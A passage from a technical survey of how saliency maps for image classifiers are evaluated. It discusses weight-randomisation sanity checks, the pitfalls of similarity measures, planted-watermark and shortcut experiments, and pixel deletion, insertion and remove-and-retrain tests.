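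Efficient MPRT is particularly weak on concentrated maps. It can detect that the concentration has disappeared but not that it has moved to other pixels, because entropy, like the Gini index, ignores where the pixels are. Suppose 99% of a map's pixels fall into the lowest bin and 1% into the highest, which gives an entropy of 0.056. If the random network's map has the same proportions but highlights entirely different pixels, the result is 0, meaning no change. If the random map instead spreads its pixels evenly over ten bins, the entropy is 2.30 and the result is about 40.

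The original test is still used, and recent papers have adopted some of the corrections. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists it among current methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports maps for 565 photographs after randomising every convolutional and linear layer, and leaves out SSIM because of the criticism from Binder and colleagues. LIME and a version of SHAP that also works by masking gave completely flat maps on the randomised ResNet-50, because the model's output no longer depended on which segments were visible. When a method uses only the model's scores, the image's edges can affect the map only through those scores.

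By contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16. The maps from SplitLRP, a version of LRP, hardly changed, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a Spearman's ρ of about 1.00. The convolutional layers kept their trained weights, so the maps could have stayed the same either because SplitLRP ignores the later layers or because it correctly shows what the earlier layers detect. Maps from a variant of SplitLRP that works at a later layer changed more.

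*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies a weather prediction model, has one of the more careful designs. It randomises the weights with five seeds and compares integrated gradients maps for trained against random, random against random, trained against the raw input, and random against the raw input. The last three comparisons are baselines for the first. For example, if the trained map resembles a random model's map no more than it resembles the raw input, the input may account for all of the similarity.

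### Measuring change in a concentrated map

A study of medical images shows how much the choice of similarity measure can change the result. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) built a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. The model computes evidence for each class in every patch and forms the class score from these values, so it has a built-in saliency map. Angelakis randomised all of the model's weights and compared the maps before and after for 28 images, four from each of seven datasets. He did the same for five other saliency methods, including attention rollout, which traces the attention between patches through the layers, and RISE, which averages the scores of randomly masked images.

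| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The model's own map barely changed by cosine similarity, but its top 10% of patches (about 20 out of 196) overlapped with the earlier ones by only 0.109, when two random sets would overlap by about 0.10. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of values, and all the values in these maps are positive, so the lists point in roughly the same direction even if the maps are unrelated. For two unrelated positive maps, cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation divided by the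 mean. If v is 0.2, it is about 0.96.

Angelakis describes integrated gradients as the method most clearly sensitive to the learned weights under every measure. The table supports this only for cosine similarity, though it also holds for a fourth measure, the divergence between the maps. The top-10% overlap for integrated gradients was more than twice the chance level and higher than for four of the other five methods, although multiplying by the input may account for some of that. When the question is whether a few highlighted patches depend on training, integrated gradients did worse here than the model's own map.

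The maps in this study must have been fairly diffuse for unrelated ones to score 0.96. For concentrated maps, the measures fail in other ways. Take two maps of 1,024 pixels, each with fifty bright pixels of value 1 and a background of random values between 0 and 0.01:

| What randomisation did | Spearman's ρ | Cosine similarity | Top-50 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the bright pixels and reshuffled the background | 0.14 | 1.00 | 100% |
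| Moved the bright pixels and kept the order of the rest | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0% |

Spearman's ρ gets both cases the wrong way round, for the same reason as Kendall's τ in the previous section. Rank correlation can therefore be low after randomisation, which most of these studies count as a pass, even when the bright pixels are exactly the same. Cosine similarity works well here, although it failed on the diffuse maps.

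SSIM can fail just as badly on a concentrated map. In a window that is black in both maps, the averages, variances and covariance are all zero, so the formula gives C₁/C₁ × C₂/C₂ = 1, a perfect match. Suppose two 224 × 224 maps are black except for one bright 6 × 6 block each, in different places. Only about 200 of the 48,400 5 × 5 windows touch either block, so the average SSIM is above 0.99 even though the maps have no bright pixel in common. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which can leave large areas of a map black. This may be why its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed as high as guided backpropagation's in the original study, although Grad-CAM passed the test overall.

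Top-k overlap avoids these errors but exaggerates small movements. If a bright line one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, its overlap with its old position is zero. Summing the attributions within small patches before comparing the maps reduces this problem.

### What passing and failing show

If a concentrated map persists after all the model's weights are randomised, it is weak evidence that the model learned to rely on the highlighted pixels. Suppose the maps of random networks highlight the same forty pixels of a photograph nine times out of ten, and so do the maps of trained networks that ignore those pixels. Finding them in a trained network's map then multiplies the odds that it relies on them by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The model may still use the pixels, as a digit classifier uses the digit, but showing that requires other evidence.

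A map that changes under randomisation may still be wrong. A program could pick forty pixels using a random number generator seeded with the network's weights. Any new weights would produce a different forty pixels, so the program would pass both tests without showing anything about the model. Real methods can come close to this. In Angelakis, the top patches in the model's own map changed about as much as they could, but on the trained model the map's rank correlation with patch occlusion was only 0.108. Sarpong and Commey therefore call both tests necessary but not sufficient.

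Randomisation can also help to interpret agreement between methods. If two methods share 60% of their top pixels on the trained network and 55% on randomised networks, most of their agreement probably comes from the image or from arithmetic the methods have in common. If the overlap falls from 60% to the chance level, the agreement must have come from training, and a shared sensitivity to edges is a poor explanation for it.

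## Planting a known feature: watermarks, markers and controlled shortcuts

Randomising a network shows whether a map depends on training, but not whether the forty highlighted pixels are the ones a trained network relies on. Nobody knows which pixels those are in an ordinary photograph, so researchers can plant a feature themselves. They add a small mark, such as a watermark, to some of the training images and control how it relates to the labels. The mark predicts the label if it appears mostly on one class, but not if it appears equally often on every class. Researchers can also leave the mark out of the training images. They train networks in each setting and compare the maps for the same marked test images.

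If the maps reflect what the networks learned, they should highlight the mark most for networks that could use it as a shortcut. If they highlight it about equally in every setting, the mark's visual prominence is the more likely explanation.

A network doesn't have to use a feature just because it predicts the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an experiment in which the background of a photograph perfectly predicted "dog" or "bird", and earlier researchers had assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone or both, so there was no single correct map. Planted-feature experiments therefore need separate evidence that the network uses the mark.

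### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, scaled them to 128 × 128 pixels, and made a pale, translucent watermark from a logo and some text. The watermark covers 1,983 pixels, or 12% of the image. They trained convolutional networks in three settings:

- Confounded: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark, which makes it a shortcut to "dog".
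- Balanced: half the images in each class have the watermark, so it carries no information about the label.
- No watermark: the networks never see it in training.

Each setting had 25 networks, trained from five random starts on each of five splits of the data. The table shows their AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
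|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermark | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The confounded networks used the watermark, since their AUROC fell by 13 percentage points when it no longer predicted the class. They must also have used the animals, because looking only for the watermark would give an AUROC of 80% on the confounded images, and the networks reached 92.3%.

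Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps for both. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a variant of integrated gradients), DeconvNet, and two versions of LRP. One was the ε-rule, and the other, LRP-αβ, treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives more weight to the positive ones. An edge filter and the raw image served as control maps. The measure was the relative importance of the watermark:

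RIW = average importance of the watermark's pixels / average importance of all pixels

Importance here means the absolute value of the attribution, averaged over the colour channels. An RIW of 1 means the watermark's pixels are no more important than the rest of the image. The first three columns of numbers give the average RIW on watermarked images. The last two show how much of the variation in RIW comes from whether the test image has the watermark, and how much from whether training was confounded or balanced.

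| Map | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark | Explained by presence | Explained by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39% | 0% |
| Raw image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 51% | 0% |

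The watermark received about twice the average importance in every setting, including the one where the networks had never seen it. On the copies without a watermark, the same area had an RIW between 1.0 and 1.2. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence is the main cause of high importance, and that what the networks learned about the watermark matters very little. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, found that popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or edge filters, and gave importance to features unrelated to the label.

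The figure of 2–3% understates the effect of training. Clark and colleagues calculated it from watermarked and unwatermarked images together, and most of the variation in that pool comes from the difference between the two kinds of image. For the watermarked images alone, a rough calculation from the averages and standard errors in their supplement gives a larger effect. The difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 11% of the variation for integrated gradients and about 20% for LRP-αβ, though training still matters less than the presence of the watermark.

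These maps were also far from concentrated on a few pixels. The watermark covered 12% of the image and received 20% to 29% of the total importance with integrated gradients, depending on the setting. The experiment shows that prominence can roughly double a region's importance, but not that it can put 90% of a map's importance on forty pixels.

### Inverting the colours

A pale watermark raises the pixel values it covers and also adds sharp edges. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with an inverted colour code, in which 0 is the lightest value and 1 the darkest. The watermark then lowers the pixel values, but the pictures look the same, the edge filter gives the same absolute values, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before.

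With Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, the watermark now reduced the importance of its area in all three settings. Integrated gradients gave the same result for the confounded and balanced networks, but showed no visible change for those trained without watermarks. DeconvNet still gave the watermark extra importance, as did LRP-αβ in at least some settings.

The four-pixel example from the section on mathematical results predicts this for integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, which here all effectively multiply by the pixel's value. The experiment shows that in trained networks the effect is large enough to reverse a finding about which region matters.

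In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles, which they stored as hue, lightness and saturation. Every method except DeconvNet gave the lightness values more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones. This happened whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training. Again, larger input values received larger attributions.

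All five methods that Clark and colleagues tested had a known reason to highlight prominent features, so the methods' agreement adds little support for the conclusion. Three multiply by the pixel's value. The other two, DeconvNet and LRP-αβ, use modified backward passes of a kind that can partly reconstruct the image or lose track of the class. The conclusion may not extend to the plain gradient, occlusion or Grad-CAM, which weren't tested.

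### Was the importance misplaced?

The results are good evidence that a feature can receive a high attribution without carrying information about the label. Clark and colleagues make the stronger claim that the attributions are largely independent of the model. That claim depends on whether the networks relied on the watermark, which they could have done even if it carried no information about the label.

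The networks trained without watermarks probably relied on the watermark when it appeared in test images. Their AUROC was 89.8% on unwatermarked images, but 87.1% on the balanced test images and 84.7% on the confounded ones, so the watermark must have changed their scores. They had no chance to learn to ignore it during training. For these networks, a saliency map that marks the watermark as important may well be correct.

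They also had the highest RIW with every method. The edge filter and the raw image give the same values for all the networks, so they can't explain this. With integrated gradients, RIW fell from 2.4 for networks trained without the watermark to 1.7 for those trained with it equally often on cats and dogs. The second group had learned to handle the watermark, and their maps reflected this to the extent that they gave it less importance.

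The balanced networks provide stronger evidence for Clark and colleagues. Their AUROC stayed between 88.6% and 89.2% on all three sets of test images. If the watermark had consistently pushed their scores towards "dog", they would have done better on the confounded images, where most of the dogs had it, and if it had pushed them towards "cat", they would have done worse. Neither happened, yet four of the five methods gave the watermark about 1.7 times the average importance.

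A network can still rely on the watermark when its AUROC is stable. AUROC only measures how well the network ranks dogs above cats, so the watermark could raise some scores and lower others without changing the AUROC much. The balanced networks may also have used parts of the watermark as a suppressor, to subtract the watermark from the fur it covered.

Suppose one pixel shows fur with the value 0.3 plus a watermark with the value 1, and a second pixel shows only the watermark. A network that subtracts the second from the first gets the fur's value back:

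| | First pixel | Second pixel | Score | Attributions | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With watermark | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | (1.3, −1) | 2.3 |
| Without watermark | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |

The attributions correctly show that the network uses both pixels, since erasing only the second would raise the score to 1.3. But the watermark as a whole has no effect on the score. Someone who saw the first map could easily conclude that the watermark had influenced the decision.

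The measurement that would decide the matter is the change in score when the watermark is the only difference between two images:

change = S(image with watermark) − S(image without watermark)

If the balanced networks' scores barely changed, the watermark's presence did not influence their decisions, and maps that give it high importance are misleading. If the scores changed a lot, the high importance may be correct. Erasing only part of the watermark would then show whether the networks use it as a suppressor.

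Clark and colleagues made these pairs of images, but they report only the maps for them, not the individual scores. For integrated gradients, the change in score can be calculated from the maps, because it equals the difference between their signed totals, apart from numerical error. Taking absolute values, as RIW does, discards this information. In the example above, the signed totals are both 0.3, while the absolute totals are 2.3 and 0.3. No reply to the study seems to have been published yet, but anyone who reruns its code could make this comparison.

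### A marker in the corner

A smaller experiment had a very different result. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from automobiles, using 300 images of each from CIFAR-10. Birchfield then trained a second network on the same images, with a white 5 × 5 marker added to the top-left corner of every automobile image. For each test image, Birchfield checked whether the most important pixel in the saliency map fell within the marker's area.

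| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient peak in marker area | Grad-CAM peak in marker area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the marker | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The marker covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels, so a random peak would fall on it 2.4% of the time. Although a white square with sharp edges is very prominent, neither method's map peaked on the marker for the network that had not learned to use it. That network's accuracy was 86.5% on clean images, so the marker had only a small effect on it.

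On clean images, the maps peak in a corner with nothing unusual in it, which is arguably correct even though it looks like an error, because the corner was still affecting the network's decisions. The network had learned to treat a white corner as a sign of an automobile, so an ordinary corner was evidence for "cat". Its accuracy fell to 63.0% without the marker, presumably because it mistook many automobiles for cats. Birchfield takes the gap between 92% and 56% as a reason to prefer Grad-CAM when the shortcut isn't visible in the image.

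These results don't contradict those of Clark and colleagues, because the experiments differ. Neither the gradient nor Grad-CAM multiplies by the pixel's value. Birchfield's marker was a perfect shortcut, whereas the watermark appeared on only 80% of the dogs and on some of the cats. The measures also differ, and a feature can receive twice the average importance without ever containing the peak. The location of the peak is more relevant to a claim about a concentrated map.

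The experiment is only a classroom demonstration, with one network per condition, and an AI model wrote the book's text, according to its preface. A larger study could easily settle whether the difference comes from the methods, by computing gradient and Grad-CAM maps for the networks of Clark and colleagues.

### Forcing a network to use the planted feature

Zhou and colleagues found a way to guarantee that a network relies on a known feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned each photograph a new label at random, so that nothing in the original image predicted it. They then altered part of each positively labelled image by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network that didn't use the alteration would have an expected accuracy of 50%. With 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% by guessing is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

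Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. Since only the altered region could reveal the label, they expected it to receive almost all the importance. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none came consistently close. SHAP did best, giving the altered region 69% of the importance on average. An even map would have given it 40%, the average share of the image it covered.

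Expecting almost 100% is too strict for some of the alterations. A network may detect an unusually bright region by comparing it with the rest of the photograph. The surrounding pixels carry no information about the random label by themselves, but they help the network interpret the pixels that do, much as a suppressor would. The network can recognise a watermark without such a comparison, so a watermark is a fairer test.

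The watermark results were the best, at least for SHAP. As a network's accuracy rises during training, its reliance on the alteration must rise too. SHAP showed a consistent increase for watermarks, while the trends for other methods and alterations were weak or noisy.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were. SHAP assigned more importance to larger watermarks, although the networks used the watermark to identify the class at every size. Because visibility can affect the map in this way, a faint shortcut that the model uses can be missing from the map, and a bright feature that is irrelevant to the model can appear in it.

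In another experiment, they kept the original label with a probability r between 0.5 and 1, so that the birds themselves became partly informative. For a nearly perfect network, they used Shapley values to derive a minimum for the altered region's share:

share of the altered region ≥ 1.5 − r

At r = 0.5, the planted feature should receive all of the attribution, and at r = 0.8 at least 70%. The share of attribution SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on images that had the watermark. For the other alterations, even SHAP didn't show this trend, although it is designed to estimate Shapley values.

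Missing watermarks also caused problems in the main experiment. Only positive images had a watermark, so its absence perfectly indicated a negative label, but the maps often detected its presence better than its absence. Methods such as LIME can mask an existing watermark but can't add a missing one. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a network may only detect watermarks and output "negative" when there is none. A map for a negative image can then highlight parts of the bird that had no role in the decision.

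They recommend testing an explanation method before applying it to a real model. Developers would train a network that has to use a known feature, then check whether the method highlights it. Given the results on visibility, the feature should be about as faint as the shortcuts the developers hope to find.

### Rules that involve several objects

A watermark is a single feature, but a classifier may combine evidence from several places. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested this in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* with artificial 64 × 64 images. Each image has a black background and up to three white objects in random positions: the letter A or B, a 10 × 10 box and a 4 × 4 box. They trained networks on seven labelling rules. One rule labels an image 1 if the large box is present, and another does so only if both boxes are present. The most complicated rules are conditional, such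 as using the letter only when the large box is missing.

Kim and colleagues could generate as many images as they liked, so they could also check that each network had learned its rule. They tested it on new images with every combination of objects, including images that differed in only one object. The same kind of comparison would settle the question about Clark and colleagues' balanced networks.

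A map counted as successful if more than half its importance fell on the objects that mattered. For the two single-object rules, most of the ten methods exceeded this level on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation did not. All the methods did worse on average for the other five rules. Only one version of LRP, under one rule, succeeded on every combination of objects that included irrelevant ones.

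The black background probably helped some of the methods on the simple rules. If black is stored as zero and an image has only one white object, gradient times input puts all the importance on that object, whatever the network has learned. The plain gradient doesn't have this advantage, which may be partly why it did worse.

Images with several objects are more revealing, because multiplying by the pixel value can't distinguish one white object from another. When an irrelevant object appeared, some of the importance shifted from the relevant object to the irrelevant one, even under the simple rules. In Kim and colleagues' examples, integrated gradients highlighted essentially every visible object under all seven rules, so a user couldn't tell from the maps which rule the network followed.

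Performance dropped further when the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. In the worst cases, every method then scored far below 50%, even for the simple rules. This makes it hard to dismiss the failures as a quirk of artificial images.

### Importance that leaks to uninformative places

A map can highlight the wrong region for reasons other than visual prominence. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses images made of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the label. The other always contains the same pattern, a square with two diagonals, so it carries no information about the label.

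The gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images. They found it in a ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network, and proved that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

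A linear model shows how it can happen. Suppose the model applies the same weights w to both blocks and adds the results:

S = w · top block + w · bottom block

The gradient is w in both places for every image, wherever the digit is. The model needs weights in both places because the digit can appear in either.

This map shows sensitivity correctly, since drawing part of a digit over the uninformative block would change the score, but it is misleading as an explanation of why this image received its label. Prominence alone can't explain the map, because the highlighted positions depend on where the network learned to look for digits. A map with leakage could therefore change completely when researchers randomise the weights, and so pass that test, while highlighting a block that didn't determine the label. The peaks in Birchfield's empty corner have a similar origin, although there the absence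 of the marker was informative.

Adversarial training largely removed the problem. Shah and colleagues found that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training improved the gradient and SmoothGrad for simple rules, but that all the methods still did worse on complex rules.

### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

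In all these experiments, the researchers knew where to look, but a developer inspecting a real model usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations still help in that situation, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

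Reliance was measured by adding the planted signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The reliance score is the share of these images that the network then reassigns to the signal's class. A network counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

Attribution methods could detect that a network relied on a visible signal, such as the tag, when the user knew about the signal and looked at images that contained it. They were less effective for the blurred background. They also produced false alarms, in which the map suggested that a normal network relied on a signal.

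These false alarms support Clark and colleagues' main concern, and they are better evidence in one respect because the researchers had checked how the networks responded to the signal. That check was incomplete because a score below 0.1 means only that the signal rarely moved an image to one particular class. The signal could still have changed the network's confidence. The researchers also compared maps using SSIM, which can be high merely because two maps are blank in the same places.

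Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who doesn't suspect a shortcut by comparing the maps of normal and shortcut-reliant networks on images without the shortcut signal. If the maps look alike, the user has no reason to be suspicious. None of the methods reliably revealed the shortcut. This may be unavoidable for some networks. If a tag affects the output only when it is present, even a perfect map of an image without the tag can't reveal the shortcut.

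Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, while others saw scores for named concepts, a ranking of influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

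No type of explanation helped people detect that the model relied on a shortcut unless they had received the warning. Among those who had, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible signals. SmoothGrad maps therefore did not help even people who knew what to look for. This result is more discouraging than the comparisons of maps, where attribution methods could at least detect a visible signal that the user already suspected.

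*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on the same task, and argues that some may be effective at detecting shortcuts the user doesn't know about.

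## Removing and keeping the highlighted pixels

Planted-feature experiments require control over the training data, which someone with a finished model and an ordinary photograph rarely has. But anyone who can run the model can edit the photograph. If forty pixels hold 90% of a map's importance, one can erase them, or erase everything else, and measure the change in the score. This tests the model's response directly, but something has to replace each erased pixel, and the model responds to the replacement as well as to the loss.

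### What researchers measure

Let H be the set of highlighted pixels. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define two simple measures:

comprehensiveness = S(x) − S(x without H)

sufficiency = S(x) − S(H alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score drops when the highlighted pixels are removed, and sufficiency is how much it drops when only those pixels are kept. A high comprehensiveness value or a low sufficiency value supports the map. Both measures come from research on text models, where deleting a word shortens the text. In an image, "without H" means that baseline values replace the pixels in H.

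Deletion and insertion curves test a map's whole ranking. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes pixels in order of importance and records the score after each step. If the ranking is right, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the areas are averages over the steps:

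deletion area ≈ average of S(x without the top k pixels)

insertion area ≈ average of S(the top k pixels alone)

Some studies report the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drops in score instead. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single figure. It also proposes optimising a ranking directly for these areas, in which case good areas are not an independent check on the ranking.

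Infidelity tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order:

infidelity = average of (φ · u − [S(x) − S(x − u)])²

Here u lists how much a random change subtracts from each pixel, and φ · u is the drop in score that the attributions imply. The attributions have to be rates per unit of pixel value, so a map of contributions must be converted first. Low infidelity means the implied drops are close to the real ones.

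For a map that concentrates on a few pixels, the start of the curve matters most, because a claim about twenty pixels has to be tested with a measurement at twenty pixels. Many studies skip this part of the curve. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, record the model's confidence in steps of 5%, which would be about 2,500 pixels per step in a 224 × 224 photograph. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes 90% of the pixels in 128 steps, still about 350 pixels per step, and tests sufficiency with 10% and 20% of the pixels.

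### Four possible results

In an invented example, a classifier gives a 224 × 224 photograph a score of 0.98 for "bicycle", and the map highlights 20 pixels. Removing them lowers the score to 0.95, and keeping only them gives 0.97. If the model answers "bicycle" whenever the score exceeds 0.5, the 20 pixels are sufficient for that answer but not necessary.

The map looks poor on comprehensiveness (0.03) and excellent on sufficiency (0.01). It also does badly on infidelity. If the contributions of the 20 pixels add up to 0.88, the map implies that removing them will cause a drop of 0.88. The actual drop is 0.03, so the squared error for that change is about 0.72.

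The drop also looks small because it is measured in probability. Going from 0.98 to 0.95 cuts the odds of "bicycle" from 49 to 1 to 19 to 1. The same proportional cut in the odds would take a score of 0.50 down to 0.28. When a model is very confident, a contribution that is clear in the logits can be hard to see in the probabilities.

The two tests have four possible combinations of results:

| Keeping only H | Removing H | What it says about reliance |
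|---|---|---|
| Decision stays | Decision changes | H is sufficient and necessary. The model needs these pixels, and they are enough. |
| Decision stays | Decision stays | H is sufficient but not necessary. Other pixels can do the same job. |
| Decision changes | Decision changes | H is necessary but not sufficient. The model needs these pixels together with others. |
| Decision changes | Decision stays | H is neither. The tests give no evidence of reliance, but do not rule it out. |

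A model may still use the highlighted pixels when removing them leaves its decision unchanged and keeping only them changes it. Suppose a model answers "bicycle" if it finds at least two of three parts: the front wheel, the rear wheel and the frame. If an image shows all three, removing the front wheel leaves two parts, so the model still answers "bicycle". Keeping only the front wheel leaves one part, so the answer changes. The front wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for the answer, but the model uses it in the same way as the other two parts.

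Controls help to interpret these results. Here are invented scores for the same photograph, including a completely blank image:

| Pixels tested | Score after removing them | Score when keeping only them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 highlighted | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 20 random | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 20 brightest | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.98 | 0.08 |

The comparison with random pixels shows that the number of pixels alone doesn't explain the result, and the blank image shows that the model doesn't predict "bicycle" by default. If the blank image had scored 0.96, the high score from keeping the 20 pixels would have meant very little. A blank image can easily score that high in a model with two classes, because the model has to assign one of them even to a grey rectangle.

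Keeping only the 20 brightest pixels works almost as well as keeping only the highlighted ones. The model's scores still show that the highlighted pixels are sufficient, but picking pixels by brightness would have found a set nearly as good, so the result is little evidence in favor of the saliency method.

One random set can be unrepresentative, so the researcher should draw many and compare the averages. The random pixels should also have the same arrangement as the highlighted ones, because deleting a solid block changes the image differently from deleting 20 scattered dots. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses this kind of control, deleting the same number of randomly chosen items.

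### When the hole causes the drop

Suppose a model's score for "bicycle" falls from 0.98 to 0.30 when a grey square covers the highlighted region. The square may have hidden the pixels the model used to recognise the bicycle, but the model may also have responded to the square itself, whose sharp outline and flat interior resemble nothing in its training photographs. This is the out-of-distribution objection, and it applies to every test that runs a model on altered images.

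In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information. The original network failed mostly because it had never seen such images.

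The choice of replacement can also determine whether a saliency method looks better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues tested a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They removed patches in the order given by each map and in random order, using four kinds of replacement. The table gives the deletion areas, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

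| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Attention masking leaves a patch out of the transformer's computations, so it needs no replacement value. Grad-CAM did much better than the random order with masking, but only barely better with black patches. The black and white values lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans, and black patches apparently disrupted the model so much that their position hardly mattered.

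Poolpol and colleagues conclude that methods perform much like random masking when patches are replaced with a fixed value. Their figures support this for black patches but not for white ones, where Grad-CAM still clearly leads. They also stress that rankings depend on the replacement. The two best methods did swap places, but the differences between them were well within the error bars. The model was only 57% accurate, and they tested it on 116 scans, so other models may behave differently.

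For a concentrated map, the objection is much more serious for sufficiency than for necessity. Removing 20 pixels changes 0.04% of a 224 × 224 photograph, whereas keeping only those 20 changes the other 99.96%. A low score after such a change may say more about the masking than about the pixels. A high score is more informative if the blank image scores low, but it could still come from a strange pattern of dots that the model happens to label "bicycle". (The next section covers searches for the smallest sufficient set, which face this problem too.)

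### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

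The new networks were trained on images with the grey pixels, so a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. The researchers tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three large image datasets and trained five networks in each setting. They used a random ranking and an edge filter as controls.

The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking at finding informative pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single map. Two of its variants did far better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

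*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later reported a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did much better than these three methods and slightly better than the paper's own method. The slight difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps.

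This result suggests that ROAR favours smooth maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a later test described below. This is probably because neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can estimate the content of scattered removed pixels from the pixels around them, but can't do the same in the middle of a large hole. A map that correctly highlights a few isolated pixels is therefore at a disadvantage.

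### Why retraining answers a different question

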